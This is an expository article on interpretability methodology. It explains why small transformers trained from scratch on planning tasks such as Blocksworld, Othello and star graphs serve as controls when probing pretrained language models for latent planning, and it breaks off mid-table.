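# Small transformers trained from scratch on planning tasks as controls for probing pretrained language models

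## What a planning probe measures and why it needs a control

A planning probe is a small classifier that predicts a language model's later steps from the model's internal activations at an earlier point. The prediction can succeed because the model had already worked those steps out, but it can also succeed for other reasons. One way to distinguish these explanations is to train a much smaller model from random weights on the same planning problems and probe it in the same way.

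The small model is an experimental control because it lacks one of the suspected causes, training on general text. (In AI safety, "control" often means keeping an untrusted system in check, which is a different subject.) No published study appears to have run the whole comparison on planning probes, so the evidence comes from studies that each ran part of it.

### Transformers, hidden states and probes

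Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. "Decoder-only" means that each position can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The network uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one new token. To produce a sentence, the model repeatedly appends the new token to the text and runs again.

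A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) searched the hidden states of GPT-J-6B for traces of upcoming words. That model has 28 layers, so a text of 500 tokens produces 14,000 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

A network's weights start as random numbers. In next-token training, an algorithm feeds the network real text and adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to raise the probability the network gives to the token that comes next in the text. Pretraining is next-token training on a very large body of general text (825 gigabytes for GPT-J). Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples that developers choose for a particular task.

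Nobody can read a hidden state by eye, so researchers train a probe. The model stays frozen. They run it on many inputs, save the hidden states from one layer and position, and attach to each the label they care about. Then they fit a classifier from the first to the second. The usual linear probe, which Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used to look for upcoming rhymes, is

softmax(Wh + b)

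where h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row of weights for each possible label, and b holds one constant per label. Multiplying W by h and adding b gives every label a score. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes the scores positive and makes them sum to one, so that they can serve as probabilities. Training changes only W and b. The result that papers report is accuracy on examples held back from the probe's training.

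Probes became popular in the second half of the 2010s for finding grammar in neural networks (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). In planning research, the label a probe is trained to predict may be, for example, a later action, the correct branch of a graph or the distance to the goal.

A planning probe is meant to detect latent planning, in which a model works out later steps inside the forward pass without writing them down. When a model lists its steps in a chain of thought, anyone can read the plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a very small example of latent planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right next word is "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. Under their definition, a model is planning only if its representation of the later word causes it to produce both that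 word and earlier words that allow it to follow. A probe cannot establish either condition, because it shows only that the information can be decoded. Finding out whether the model uses the information requires causal tests, which alter a hidden state and measure the effect on the output.

The choice of label also matters, because some labels describe the present. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem in which a robot arm rearranges colored blocks into required stacks, a probe can predict where the blocks are now or which block the arm will pick up three moves later. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) probed for the current state. Its probes recovered perfectly whether the arm was empty but did much worse on which block sat on which. Good scores on labels like these show that a model keeps track of the current state.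 Even a system that only picks its next move needs to do that, so evidence for planning has to come from labels about future steps.

### Blocksworld probes in Llama-2 and Vicuna

*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that probed for both. The models it used are old now, but its design is simple, and a control would fill its gaps.

Men and colleagues generated Blocksworld problems with four to six colors and optimal solutions of up to six steps, counting picking a block up and putting it down as separate steps. They fine-tuned all the weights of two open models of about seven billion parameters, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, for three passes through 567 solved problems. On the hardest level, with six blocks and six steps, the models completed 61% and 63% of plans correctly. The team sampled 400 of the correct plans at that level, using 320 to train probes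 and 80 to test them. They fitted separate probes for each layer and each part of the prompt (the initial state, the goal state and the individual steps), and tried both linear probes and nonlinear ones with a hidden layer.

The table shows the accuracy of the probes for future steps when the model is at step 1. Each value is a maximum, apparently taken across layers.

| Step predicted | Llama-2, linear | Llama-2, nonlinear | Vicuna, linear | Vicuna, nonlinear |
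|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Men and colleagues emphasized that, at the first step, a linear probe predicted the answer to the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51. By the fifth step, its accuracy on the same answer had risen to 0.80. They concluded that the models encode a few near-term decisions in advance, less reliably as the distance grows. Later work on other tasks found a similar effect of distance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models during chain-of-thought reasoning and found that their hidden states mostly support the next local move.

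The accuracy of 0.51 is hard to judge without a suitable baseline. The 0.17 expected from guessing evenly among six colors is probably the wrong comparison, because the answers may not be evenly spread and "table" is also a possible answer when the arm puts a block down. If most six-step plans begin by moving a block out of the way, a probe that always predicts "table" for step 2 would score very well without using any information from the model. Men and colleagues report no scores for always guessing the most common answer, for shuffled labels or for an untrained network. With only 80 test plans, the 0.51 also has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way.

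Emami and colleagues also object to the task itself, pointing out that Men and colleagues turned planning into a fill-in-the-blank classification problem. The prompt supplied "pick-up" or "stack white on-top-of", and the model supplied the missing word. Men and colleagues had practical reasons for this, since open models of the time struggled to write complete plans and their analysis methods needed a single correct answer at each blank. Still, the format removes much of what makes planning hard. The model never chooses what kind of action comes next, and every answer except "table" is a color already printed in the prompt. Emami and colleagues had their own models write entire plans. Their objection weakens the claim that the probe decoded "planning" more than it weakens the finding that future answers can be decoded. The format also makes it easier to find simple explanations for the probe's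 accuracy.

### Five sources of a high score

At least five things can raise a planning probe's accuracy, and all of them can operate at once: surface cues in the input, learning by the probe, the architecture, training on the task, and pretraining.

The most mundane explanation for a probe's accuracy is surface cues in the problem text. In the sample problem that Men and colleagues print, the initial state includes the pile "white on gray on red on blue", and the blocks to pick up at steps 1 and 3 are white and gray, the first two in that pile. The arm can only lift the top block, so reading down the tallest pile is a decent way to guess the order of pick-ups. A cue like this might explain why the probes did better on step 3 than on step 2, which is odd if accuracy simply fades with distance. The goal state also contains cues, since "gray on black" gives the position of gray. In *The Depth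 Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) chose not to use Blocksworld because shallow heuristics can score fairly well on it.

Cues like these can be strong in ordinary text too. When Pal and colleagues predicted tokens beyond the next one, a table of word-pair frequencies got 20.1% right without using a hidden state, while their best method passed 48%. Hanna and Ameisen give the extreme example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but no one would say the model plans. A probe can also score well when the label is not in the hidden state. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), classifiers scored above 50% on a concept that was absent from the representation, because a correlated feature was present.

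The probe can also compute part of the answer itself. It is a trained model, and a powerful enough probe can recover any property that can be computed from the input, a point that *Excess Separability* (2026) takes from earlier information-theoretic work on probing. This is a serious problem in Blocksworld. Each test problem has one optimal solution, so the initial and goal states determine all six answers, and a powerful enough probe could solve the puzzle from a hidden state that merely preserved the prompt.

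Keeping the probe linear limits what it can compute, but less than one might expect. Llama-2-7b's hidden states have 4,096 entries and Men and colleagues had 320 training plans, so even a linear probe has enough free weights to fit almost any labels on the training set. Testing on held-out plans detects pure memorization, but not a probe that has learned a simple rule linking the wording of the prompt to the answer. Reassuringly, the nonlinear probes in the table beat the linear ones by at most 0.02, so extra computing power in the probe added almost nothing. To measure the probe's own contribution directly, researchers subtract its accuracy on arbitrary labels from its accuracy on the real ones, a difference known as selectivity.

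The architecture contributes to a probe's score even before any training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several studies in which probes could still decode a good deal from networks with randomized weights. Random weights still give different tokens different vectors, and random attention still mixes earlier tokens into later positions. The hidden state at the end of a prompt therefore contains information about the whole prompt in mixed form, and a linear probe can recover part of it. Probing an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score comes this way.

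Men and colleagues fine-tuned both models on solved Blocksworld problems before probing them, so the fine-tuning may have produced whatever the probes found. If so, the result is evidence about transformers trained on Blocksworld, and only weak evidence about what Llama-2 learned in pretraining. Task training can also produce real latent planning. Xu and colleagues trained a transformer of 1.6 million parameters from scratch on a graph-search puzzle, scoring it only on the final answer, and it learned to solve problems that need three steps of internal look-ahead.

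Pretraining is another possible source of the probe's score, and the one most readers of a probing paper have in mind when they hear that a language model "plans". It could have mattered a great deal here, because three passes through 567 problems in batches of 20 come to about 85 weight updates. It would be surprising if a seven-billion-parameter network could go from random weights to getting 61% of plans right in that time. Pretraining might raise the probe's score by giving the model a general ability to look ahead, which would be planning. Or it might give the model good representations of color words, lists and the word "on", which would make everything in the prompt, including cues, easier for a linear probe to pick out even if the model doesn't plan.

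Some studies avoid the overlap with task training by probing models as released. Ma and Rui did not fine-tune their models on verse. They measured how much better a probe could predict the upcoming rhyme from the line break than from the first word of the next line. In Google's Gemma-3 family, this gap grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. Fine-tuning by the experimenters can't explain that result, but it is still unclear whether the models learned to prepare rhymes from a general skill or from the large amount of rhyming verse that pretraining text presumably contains. The larger models also differ from the smaller ones in more than their training.

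A small control model most directly tests the contribution of pretraining, because it starts from random weights and trains only on the planning data. If the problems, labels and probing procedure stay the same, the other four sources can affect its probe score much as they affect the pretrained model's. If its probe does about as well, pretraining was not necessary for a score that high. If its probe does worse, pretraining is a possible explanation, but so are the pretrained model's greater size and any difference in how well the two models solve the task. Comparing the small model with an untrained copy of itself, using the same inputs, also helps isolate the effect of task training.

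A small transformer trained from scratch is much less help in controlling for surface cues and the probe's own learning. Both can raise the score in either model, so a tie might mean only that both probes found the same shortcut. If someone trained a small transformer on Men and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank problems and its probe also predicted the sixth answer half the time, we would have good reason to stop attributing the 0.51 to Llama-2's pretraining. We still wouldn't know whether either network had planned anything.

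## What a small model trained only on the task can show

If we know only that a small control model was trained on the planning data, its probe score indicates what a model can learn from that data. If we also have good grounds, before probing it, to believe that it plans or that it can't, we can use the model to test the probe.

### Three uses of a small model

The least demanding use of a small model is to test whether the task data alone can produce the information that the probe decodes. This test requires no theory of how the small model works. If a probe performs much better on the trained model than on an untrained copy, the task data was enough to produce that information.

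A positive control is a model known to plan, on which the probe should succeed. If the probe fails on that model, researchers have reason to distrust its negative results on other models. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) similarly used small models trained from scratch on chess and Othello transcripts to evaluate dictionary learning, which breaks hidden states down into simpler features. The moves in a board game determine the position exactly, so researchers can check the results against the true position.

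A negative control is a model that cannot plan or has no need to, so the probe should fail on it. One way to make one is to alter the training so that preparing later steps has no benefit. If the probe still succeeds, it is detecting something other than a plan. An untrained copy can't plan either, but it is a weaker test because it also lacks everything else that training provides, such as orderly representations of colors and piles.

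To use a model as a positive or negative control, researchers need evidence from outside the probe about how the model solves the task. Success on the planning task is not enough, because the model may use a shortcut. The evidence is most convincing when researchers design the task so that a small network has only one practical way to succeed.

### Othello-GPT and what game records can teach

The best-known learnability result comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so the color of a square depends on the history of the game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, from random weights on lists of moves, with one token per move. The network never saw the board or the rules. They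 trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games from a collection of about 140,000. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% after training on championship games, compared with 93.29% before training.

The team then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across the eight layers.

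| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time, and probing a network with random weights cuts that error nearly in half. Training the network on 20 million games lowered the linear probe's error by only about six more points. The nonlinear probe did far better on the trained network. It had barely beaten the linear probe on the random network, so its own computing power can't explain the improvement. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

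The problem was that the linear probes were trained to label pieces as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, noticed that the network predicts moves for both players in turn and encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. With those labels, a linear probe on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy. Both teams also changed the predicted moves by editing the board representation, so the network uses it. Anyone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network barely encodes the board, when in fact it tracks the board almost perfectly. A planning probe could go wrong in the same way, for example if it predicts a block's color while the model encodes the block's place in the pile.

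Nanda and colleagues report linear-probe accuracies of 34% to 37% on a random network, while the error rates in the original paper imply 71% to 73%. The difference is unexplained. The lower figures are also well below the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got by always choosing the most likely state for each square at that point in the game, so their probe on the random network may have been poorly fitted. This doesn't undermine the 99.6% result, but it does show that an untrained copy is a good baseline only if researchers fit its probe as carefully as the others.

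A more recent preprint, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), compared the Othello probes with a stricter baseline that uses no network. Garg gave a classifier the list of which player had placed each disc, without working out any flips, and it got 80% of squares right. Garg puts the linear probe for black and white at 74%, and even the best linear result in the original paper (79.6%) only matches the baseline. The probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 92% of the gap between its own baseline of 81% and a perfect score. So the claim that Othello-GPT learned something about flips still holds, but the evidence for it comes from the "mine" and "yours" probe and, less firmly, from the nonlinear probe, which closed 45% of the gap when Garg refitted it.

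The amount of training data also matters. Probes scored worse on the Othello-GPT trained on championship games than on the one trained on 20 million random games, and Nanda and colleagues' linear method had worked poorly on the championship model. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the cause was too few games rather than something about human play. He trained models of 25 million and 50 million parameters from scratch on 16 million human chess games. Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.1% and 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% on untrained copies. A small control model that fails after training on a few hundred solved planning problems may therefore have needed more of them.

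### A task that rewards preparing for later tokens

All these board labels describe the present position, so we can't use them to test whether a probe detects preparation for later steps. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduces a task for this purpose.

At each position, a language model has to predict only the next token, yet its hidden states also contain information about later tokens. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations, of which only the first resembles planning. Under pre-caching, the model computes information it doesn't need for the current prediction because that information will help with later ones. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the information that helps with the current prediction also happens to help with later ones.

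The task uses sequences of 64 random numbers x, each with a switch z that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At position n, the network must output

yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

When the switch is off, the network only has to copy the current number. When it is on, the network has to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers. The sine of the current number can therefore affect only the next ten answers, not the current one. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine at each position in its first layer and add up ten of them in its second. If it doesn't compute the sines in advance, it has to compute all ten at once in the second layer, which is much harder for a network of this size (about 0.4 million weights, going by its dimensions).

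Wu and colleagues fitted linear probes to each layer's hidden states to predict sin(10xₙ) and the sines of earlier numbers. Because the labels are continuous, they scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the label that the probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They chose a label that a linear probe could not compute from the input, since the correlation between xₙ and sin(10xₙ) is below 10⁻²⁰. In Blocksworld, a probe might use cues in the prompt or solve part of the puzzle itself, but this design rules out both.

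The results matched the two-step strategy closely. The embeddings entering the first layer contained only xₙ. After the first layer, the probes recovered the sine of the current number but none of the earlier ones. After the second, they also recovered the sines of all ten previous numbers. This pattern held even at p = 0.01, where about nine sines in ten never contribute to any answer. The team scored the probes on the same data used to fit them, but with 50,000 sequences and hidden states of only 128 numbers, the probes could overfit only slightly.

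A second set of networks had the same architecture but was trained myopically. In ordinary training, an error at one position changes the weights partly through the hidden states at earlier positions, which pushes those states to become more useful later. Myopic training blocks that signal, so a later position can still read earlier hidden states, but its error doesn't train the network to make them more useful. The myopic networks nearly failed at the sine task. Their errors were between 0.97 and 1.26, where always answering zero gives 1.26, while the ordinary networks' errors were between 0.003 and 0.096.

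This pair of networks is the closest the literature has to a positive and a negative control for look-ahead, but it has two weaknesses. First, the myopic network can't do the task, so any difference between the two networks' hidden states could come from its general incompetence as well as from missing preparation. Second, storing a sine for later falls well short of planning, since the task has no goal and no choice between actions. A probe that passes on this pair can detect stored intermediate results, but a planning probe would still need a positive control that plans.

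### The contrast with GPT-2 and Pythia

For natural language, Wu and colleagues compared prediction error rather than using probes. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from random weights on 4.6 million short passages, once normally and once myopically. The loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability, was 3.28 for the normal version, 3.40 for the myopic one, and 5.33 for a version that had no access to earlier tokens. GPT-2 therefore depends heavily on earlier hidden states, but its loss rises only slightly when training does not prepare those states for later use. This favors the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

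They repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap widened with size from 70 million parameters upward. They took this as a sign that larger models do more pre-caching. The evidence is less direct than for GPT-2 because the Pythia models started from pretrained checkpoints, which had already learned with the normal training signal. The gap may therefore partly reflect how well a model of each size adapts to losing that signal.

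Both families are old, but recent work still uses the distinction. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) builds on it, describing each hidden state as having to both predict the next token and prepare information for later positions. The most thorough follow-up, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn's *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), complicates the use of myopic models as negative controls. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it is useful at one position will also be computed at others, including ones where it has no immediate use. In toy tasks, Rofin and colleagues found that probes did worst on networks trained myopically with separate weights for early and late positions. Removing either restriction improved the scores. A probe can therefore succeed on a myopic model without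 being faulty.

The same team also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. The myopic models predicted text much worse than the others, with a loss of 3.29 against 2.53, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations scored about the same on both kinds of model. A negative control should give this result for probes that have nothing to do with look-ahead. If a planning probe also scored the same on a myopic model, we should doubt that it was detecting preparation.

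Rofin and colleagues then looked at Gemma 2, a pretrained model with two billion parameters. For many features in its hidden states, they estimated how much removing each feature disturbed later predictions compared with the next prediction. The features that mattered most for later predictions contributed less than others to a linear map that predicted tokens up to five positions ahead. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is a good reason to distrust future-token probes on ordinary text, but it is less informative about problems that a model can't solve without looking ahead.

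### Four possible outcomes

Running one probe on a small control and one on a pretrained model has four possible results. In the table, a probe "succeeds" if it clearly beats both its score on an untrained copy of the model and the score achievable from the problem text alone. Real scores won't always be clear successes or failures.

| Small control | Pretrained model | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
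|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Task data is enough to produce the decodable information, so the score is no evidence for an effect of pretraining | Whether either model plans, and whether they learned the information in the same way |
| Fails | Succeeds | The pretrained model has something the control lacks | Whether that is pretraining, size, or more skill at the task |
| Succeeds | Fails | The label and the probe can work, so the failure says something about the pretrained model | Whether the information is missing, or present in another layer, position or form |
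| Fails | Fails | Very little | Whether the fault lies with the models, the label, the probe or the amount of data |

The table applies only when nobody knows how the control solves the task. If we know from other evidence that the control plans, and the probe fails on it, then the probe is at fault, and its failure on the pretrained model isn't evidence that the model doesn't plan. If we know that the control doesn't plan, and the probe succeeds on it anyway, then success on the pretrained model isn't evidence of planning.

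When probes fail on both the pretrained model and the small one, the small model may have too few parameters. A researcher who trained only one size could mistake this for a problem with the data. Garg trained transformers of five sizes to estimate an average effect from several noisy studies, then probed them for an intermediate quantity they would need. The probe's R² was 0.64 for the largest model, which had 794,000 parameters. For the smallest, which had 3,300, it averaged 0.28 and varied so much between runs that Garg left that model out of the comparisons.

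If a probe succeeds on the small model but fails on the pretrained one, that is more informative than failure on both, but it does not prove that the pretrained model lacks the information. The small model is trained only on the planning task, so it may represent the task prominently in its hidden states, while the pretrained model may keep the same information in a form that is harder for the probe to read. The Othello labels show how completely a linear probe can miss information that is there.

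### When only the pretrained model's probe succeeds

A researcher who believes in the benefits of pretraining would hope for this result. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) obtained a version of it in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, using labels for the current state rather than for future steps.

The study used BART and T5, two older language models in which one part of the network reads the text and another writes the continuation. It fine-tuned both on two datasets, Alchemy and TextWorld. In Alchemy, people give instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of colored liquid. In TextWorld, a text game, a player moves objects around. The probes predicted facts such as what a beaker contained or whether a chest was open after a series of actions. The study also included a condition without pretraining, in which the network trained from random weights on the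 task text alone. The table shows the percentage of entities (beakers, objects or pairs of objects) for which the probe got every fact right.

| Condition | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| BART, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| BART, pretrained only | 69.3 | 91.1 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Task training only, no pretraining | 62.8 | 81.2 |
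| Random weights, no training | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Guess the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

On the model without pretraining, the probe did no better than the best simple guess on either dataset. In Alchemy it did slightly worse than on an untrained network. On a stricter measure, which counts a situation only if every fact about it is right, the probe recovered 14.4% of TextWorld situations, compared with 11.3% from random weights and 53.8% from T5. Li, Nye and Andreas attribute the decodable information mainly to pretraining, and the scores for models with pretraining alone support this.

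The comparison shows that pretraining helped when there were only 3,657 training examples, the number in Alchemy, but not that a larger amount of task text would be insufficient. A large network that starts from random weights may learn very little from so few examples, and a model that hasn't learned the task can't be expected to track beakers. The Othello and chess results suggest that the outcome could be different with millions of examples. The network without pretraining was a full-size control with roughly BART's dimensions, so size doesn't explain the difference, as it could with a small control.

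BART and T5 are very different from current models, but later work, such as the Blocksworld study by Emami and colleagues, has applied this kind of probing to newer ones.

### When both probes succeed

A probe can score well on both a small model and a pretrained model even if the two compute their answers very differently, because its accuracy depends only on whether some function of the hidden state predicts the label. In Blocksworld, for example, a small model might learn to read down the tallest pile, while a pretrained model searches for a solution. If the two methods usually give the same sixth step, a probe for that step could be equally accurate on both models.

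Models trained on the same data can compute the same information at different layers. Karvonen's two chess models were within half a point of each other in probe accuracy, but the eight-layer model represented the board best by layer 6, while the sixteen-layer model didn't reach similar accuracy until layer 12. A single model can also use more than one method. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in a game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became decodable. It may use simpler rules at that stage, although editing the board representation still changed its moves.

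Similar representations in a small control and a pretrained planner would be stronger evidence of a shared solution than equal accuracies. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, ranging from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned highly similar board features. But every model that tracks an Othello game correctly must arrive at the same board. A planning problem may have several good solutions and many ways to search for them, so we should expect less agreement, even between models that both plan.

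## Choosing the planning task and generating the data

Both models train on the planning task, and the probe's labels come from it, so a poor choice of task can spoil the comparison. The first step of a correct plan must depend on later steps, since otherwise a model can do well without planning. The problem text must not contain cues that give the answer away. The difficulty must be adjustable, because a small model may fail completely on problems that a pretrained model solves. The labels must be exact, which in practice means a program can compute them for every problem. Both models must be able to process the same problems, so the task can't rely on knowledge that only general text provides.

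No common task meets all these requirements without some care. The star graph comes closest, and researchers have documented its pitfalls unusually well.

### A small star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, proposed the star graph as a minimal test of lookahead. Several branches of equal length leave one start node, and the model must write out the branch that ends at a given goal. The nodes have arbitrary names, usually numbers. Here is a graph with three branches of three nodes each, counting the start node that they share:

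- 4 → 7 → 2
- 4 → 1 → 9
- 4 → 5 → 3

The model doesn't see the branches laid out like this. It receives the six edges in random order, each written from the inner node to the outer one, and then a query that names the start and the goal:

- Edges: 1 9 | 4 5 | 7 2 | 4 1 | 5 3 | 4 7
- Query: 4 9
- Correct answer: 4 1 9

The query already contains the 4 and the 9, so the model only has to work out the 1. Three nodes follow 4 in the edge list, and a model that doesn't use the goal will pick the right one a third of the time. To do better, it can trace back from 9 through the edge "1 9" to find 1, or follow all three branches from 4 and keep the one that reaches 9. Either way, it has to use a later part of the path to choose the first step.

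Branches of two nodes would remove the need for lookahead, because the start would connect directly to three possible goals and the model could copy the right one from the query. Each node beyond the second adds one backward lookup, so a branch of M nodes requires M − 2 lookups. With D branches, the chance level is 1/D. Researchers can therefore adjust the depth of the search and the number of options separately.

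The three-node version is too easy for a real study, because a model can solve it by finding the goal in the edge list and copying the number before it. It also leaves nothing to probe for, since one of the two nodes after the start is the model's next output and the other is in the query. A four-node branch adds a node that is neither, but that node is still next to the goal in the edge list. Five nodes is therefore a sensible minimum, and the depth of the small network limits how much longer the branches can be.

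### Why star graphs are hard to learn

In ordinary next-token training, the network predicts each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have got those wrong itself. This is called teacher forcing, and on star graphs it creates a shortcut. Suppose the correct answer is 29 12 6 59 2. To predict 6, the network only needs to find the edge that starts with the previous token, 12. The same lookup gives 59 and then 2. Only the 12 requires lookahead, because several edges start with 29.

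Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the cheat, it can predict most of the answer without using the goal. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that this leaves too little training signal for the crucial early decision. The network then chooses a branch at random and follows it correctly, even when it leads to the wrong end. A program that checks the answer and backtracks might fix small errors that accumulate over a long answer, but it can't fix a model that never learned how to choose the first step.

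Bachmann and Nagarajan found the failure in a fine-tuned GPT-2, a smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that all the models stayed at chance even with two branches of five nodes. Probing the two GPT-2 models for planning would therefore reveal almost nothing.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the diagnosis. He trained small decoder-only models from scratch and confirmed that they fail on the standard task, even after 100 million examples. But he also found several minor changes that make small star graphs learnable:

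- hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens during training
- choosing the goal from anywhere along the branch instead of always using its end
- mixing branches of different lengths
- training on certain trees and testing on star graphs

Some of these changes work even though the cheat is still available, so the cheat alone can't explain the failure. Frydenlund argues that they work because they break the search into easier pieces. A network that can trace a goal back by one edge has part of what it needs to trace one back by three. The standard task presents only the full-length search. Its later answer tokens could have taught the shorter searches, but the network learns to predict them with the cheat instead.

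The order of the edges also matters. Because no token can attend to later ones, the network needs different procedures depending on whether "12 6" comes before or after "6 59". When Frydenlund kept each branch's edges in outward order but interleaved them with edges from other branches, the models could learn the task without any other change. Also keeping each branch's edges together would create a new shortcut, because the correct first step would always be a fixed number of positions before the goal.

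In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) got standard transformers to solve star graphs with perfect accuracy without simplifying the search. The main change was to train the network to predict every token in the sequence, including the graph description, instead of only the answer. Training on the answer alone took far more examples. It isn't obvious why predicting a randomly ordered list of random edges should help, and Trainin and colleagues say the effect needs more study.

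Both Frydenlund and Trainin and colleagues generated new problems throughout training, while the original experiments used a fixed set. This difference can determine whether an experiment succeeds. Choosing the goal from anywhere along the branch worked in Frydenlund's setup, but it worked in only 3 of 20 runs under the original settings, which also had a larger pool of node names and placed the query after the graph. So if a small control model stays at chance on star graphs, the training recipe is a more likely cause than the model's size. There is little point in probing the model until it does better.

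Trainin and colleagues also tested variants of the task that could serve as controls. In one, the model writes the path backward from the goal, so every step is a single lookup and the model can begin writing without having computed the node next to the start. If a probe finds that node just as easily in this model when it begins writing, the probe probably isn't detecting lookahead. In another variant, the model predicts only the first step, which removes the cheat because there are no later tokens to predict.

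Frydenlund's more basic objection to the star graph is that it may not test planning. In one experiment, he had models first write down the two ends of each branch in pairs. The models could correctly name one end but not connect it to the other, although this only requires following edges, with no choice to make. He concluded that reconstructing the branch is the hard part, and he warns against using graph search as a stand-in for other kinds of search. His warning is a good reason not to generalize from star graphs to tasks such as writing software, but the star graph still works for testing a probe. If no shortcut is available, a model that beats chance must have used information from further along the branch before it wrote the first step, and the probe should detect this.

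### ALPINE, Blocksworld and grid navigation

Similar-looking path-finding tasks can require very different computations. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also trains a model to write a path from a start node to a goal, but every problem uses the same graph, which the prompt never describes. The model must learn the graph from training examples such as "s t s a b c t", where s is the start, t is the goal, and the rest is a valid path between them.

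For a simplified one-layer transformer, Wang and colleagues showed that the probability of moving from node i to node k on the way to goal t is

softmax over k of [Wᴹ(i, k) + Wⱽ(t, k)]

Training raises the entries of Wᴹ for pairs of nodes connected by an edge in the training paths, and the entries of Wⱽ for nodes that appeared on a path to the goal t. The network therefore chooses a neighbor that appeared on a training path to t. The team found much the same pattern in ordinary one-layer transformers trained on graphs of 100 and 200 nodes.

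A model like this can produce correct paths without working out later steps, because it has stored which nodes lead where. But if the training paths show that a leads to b and that b leads to c, and no single path shows both, the model doesn't infer that a leads to c. Accuracy was much lower on problems that required joining several segments, even with six layers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, because assigning probability to a route that never appears in the data would increase the loss.

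ALPINE's task is therefore a poor positive control, but it could provide negative ones. A one-layer model that uses stored tables can do the task without looking ahead. If a probe decodes that model's later steps, it must be exploiting the fact that the current node and the goal largely determine the route on a fixed graph.

Blocksworld may have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues treat it as path-finding on a graph whose nodes are arrangements of blocks, and their results matched those on abstract graphs. With few blocks, a model could memorize much of that graph. Blocksworld has exact labels and an obvious way to raise the difficulty. But the order of the piles provides cues, and the puzzle may have appeared in a pretrained model's training data.

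On an open grid, a model can choose each step from the goal's relative position, without computing the next one. If the goal is two squares east and one north, for example, moving east or north is always correct. There are also several shortest paths, so the label for the third step is ambiguous unless a rule picks one. Walls would help make planning ahead necessary by forcing detours.

| Task | Does the first step require later ones? | Where the model gets the map | Main shortcut |
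|---|---|---|---|
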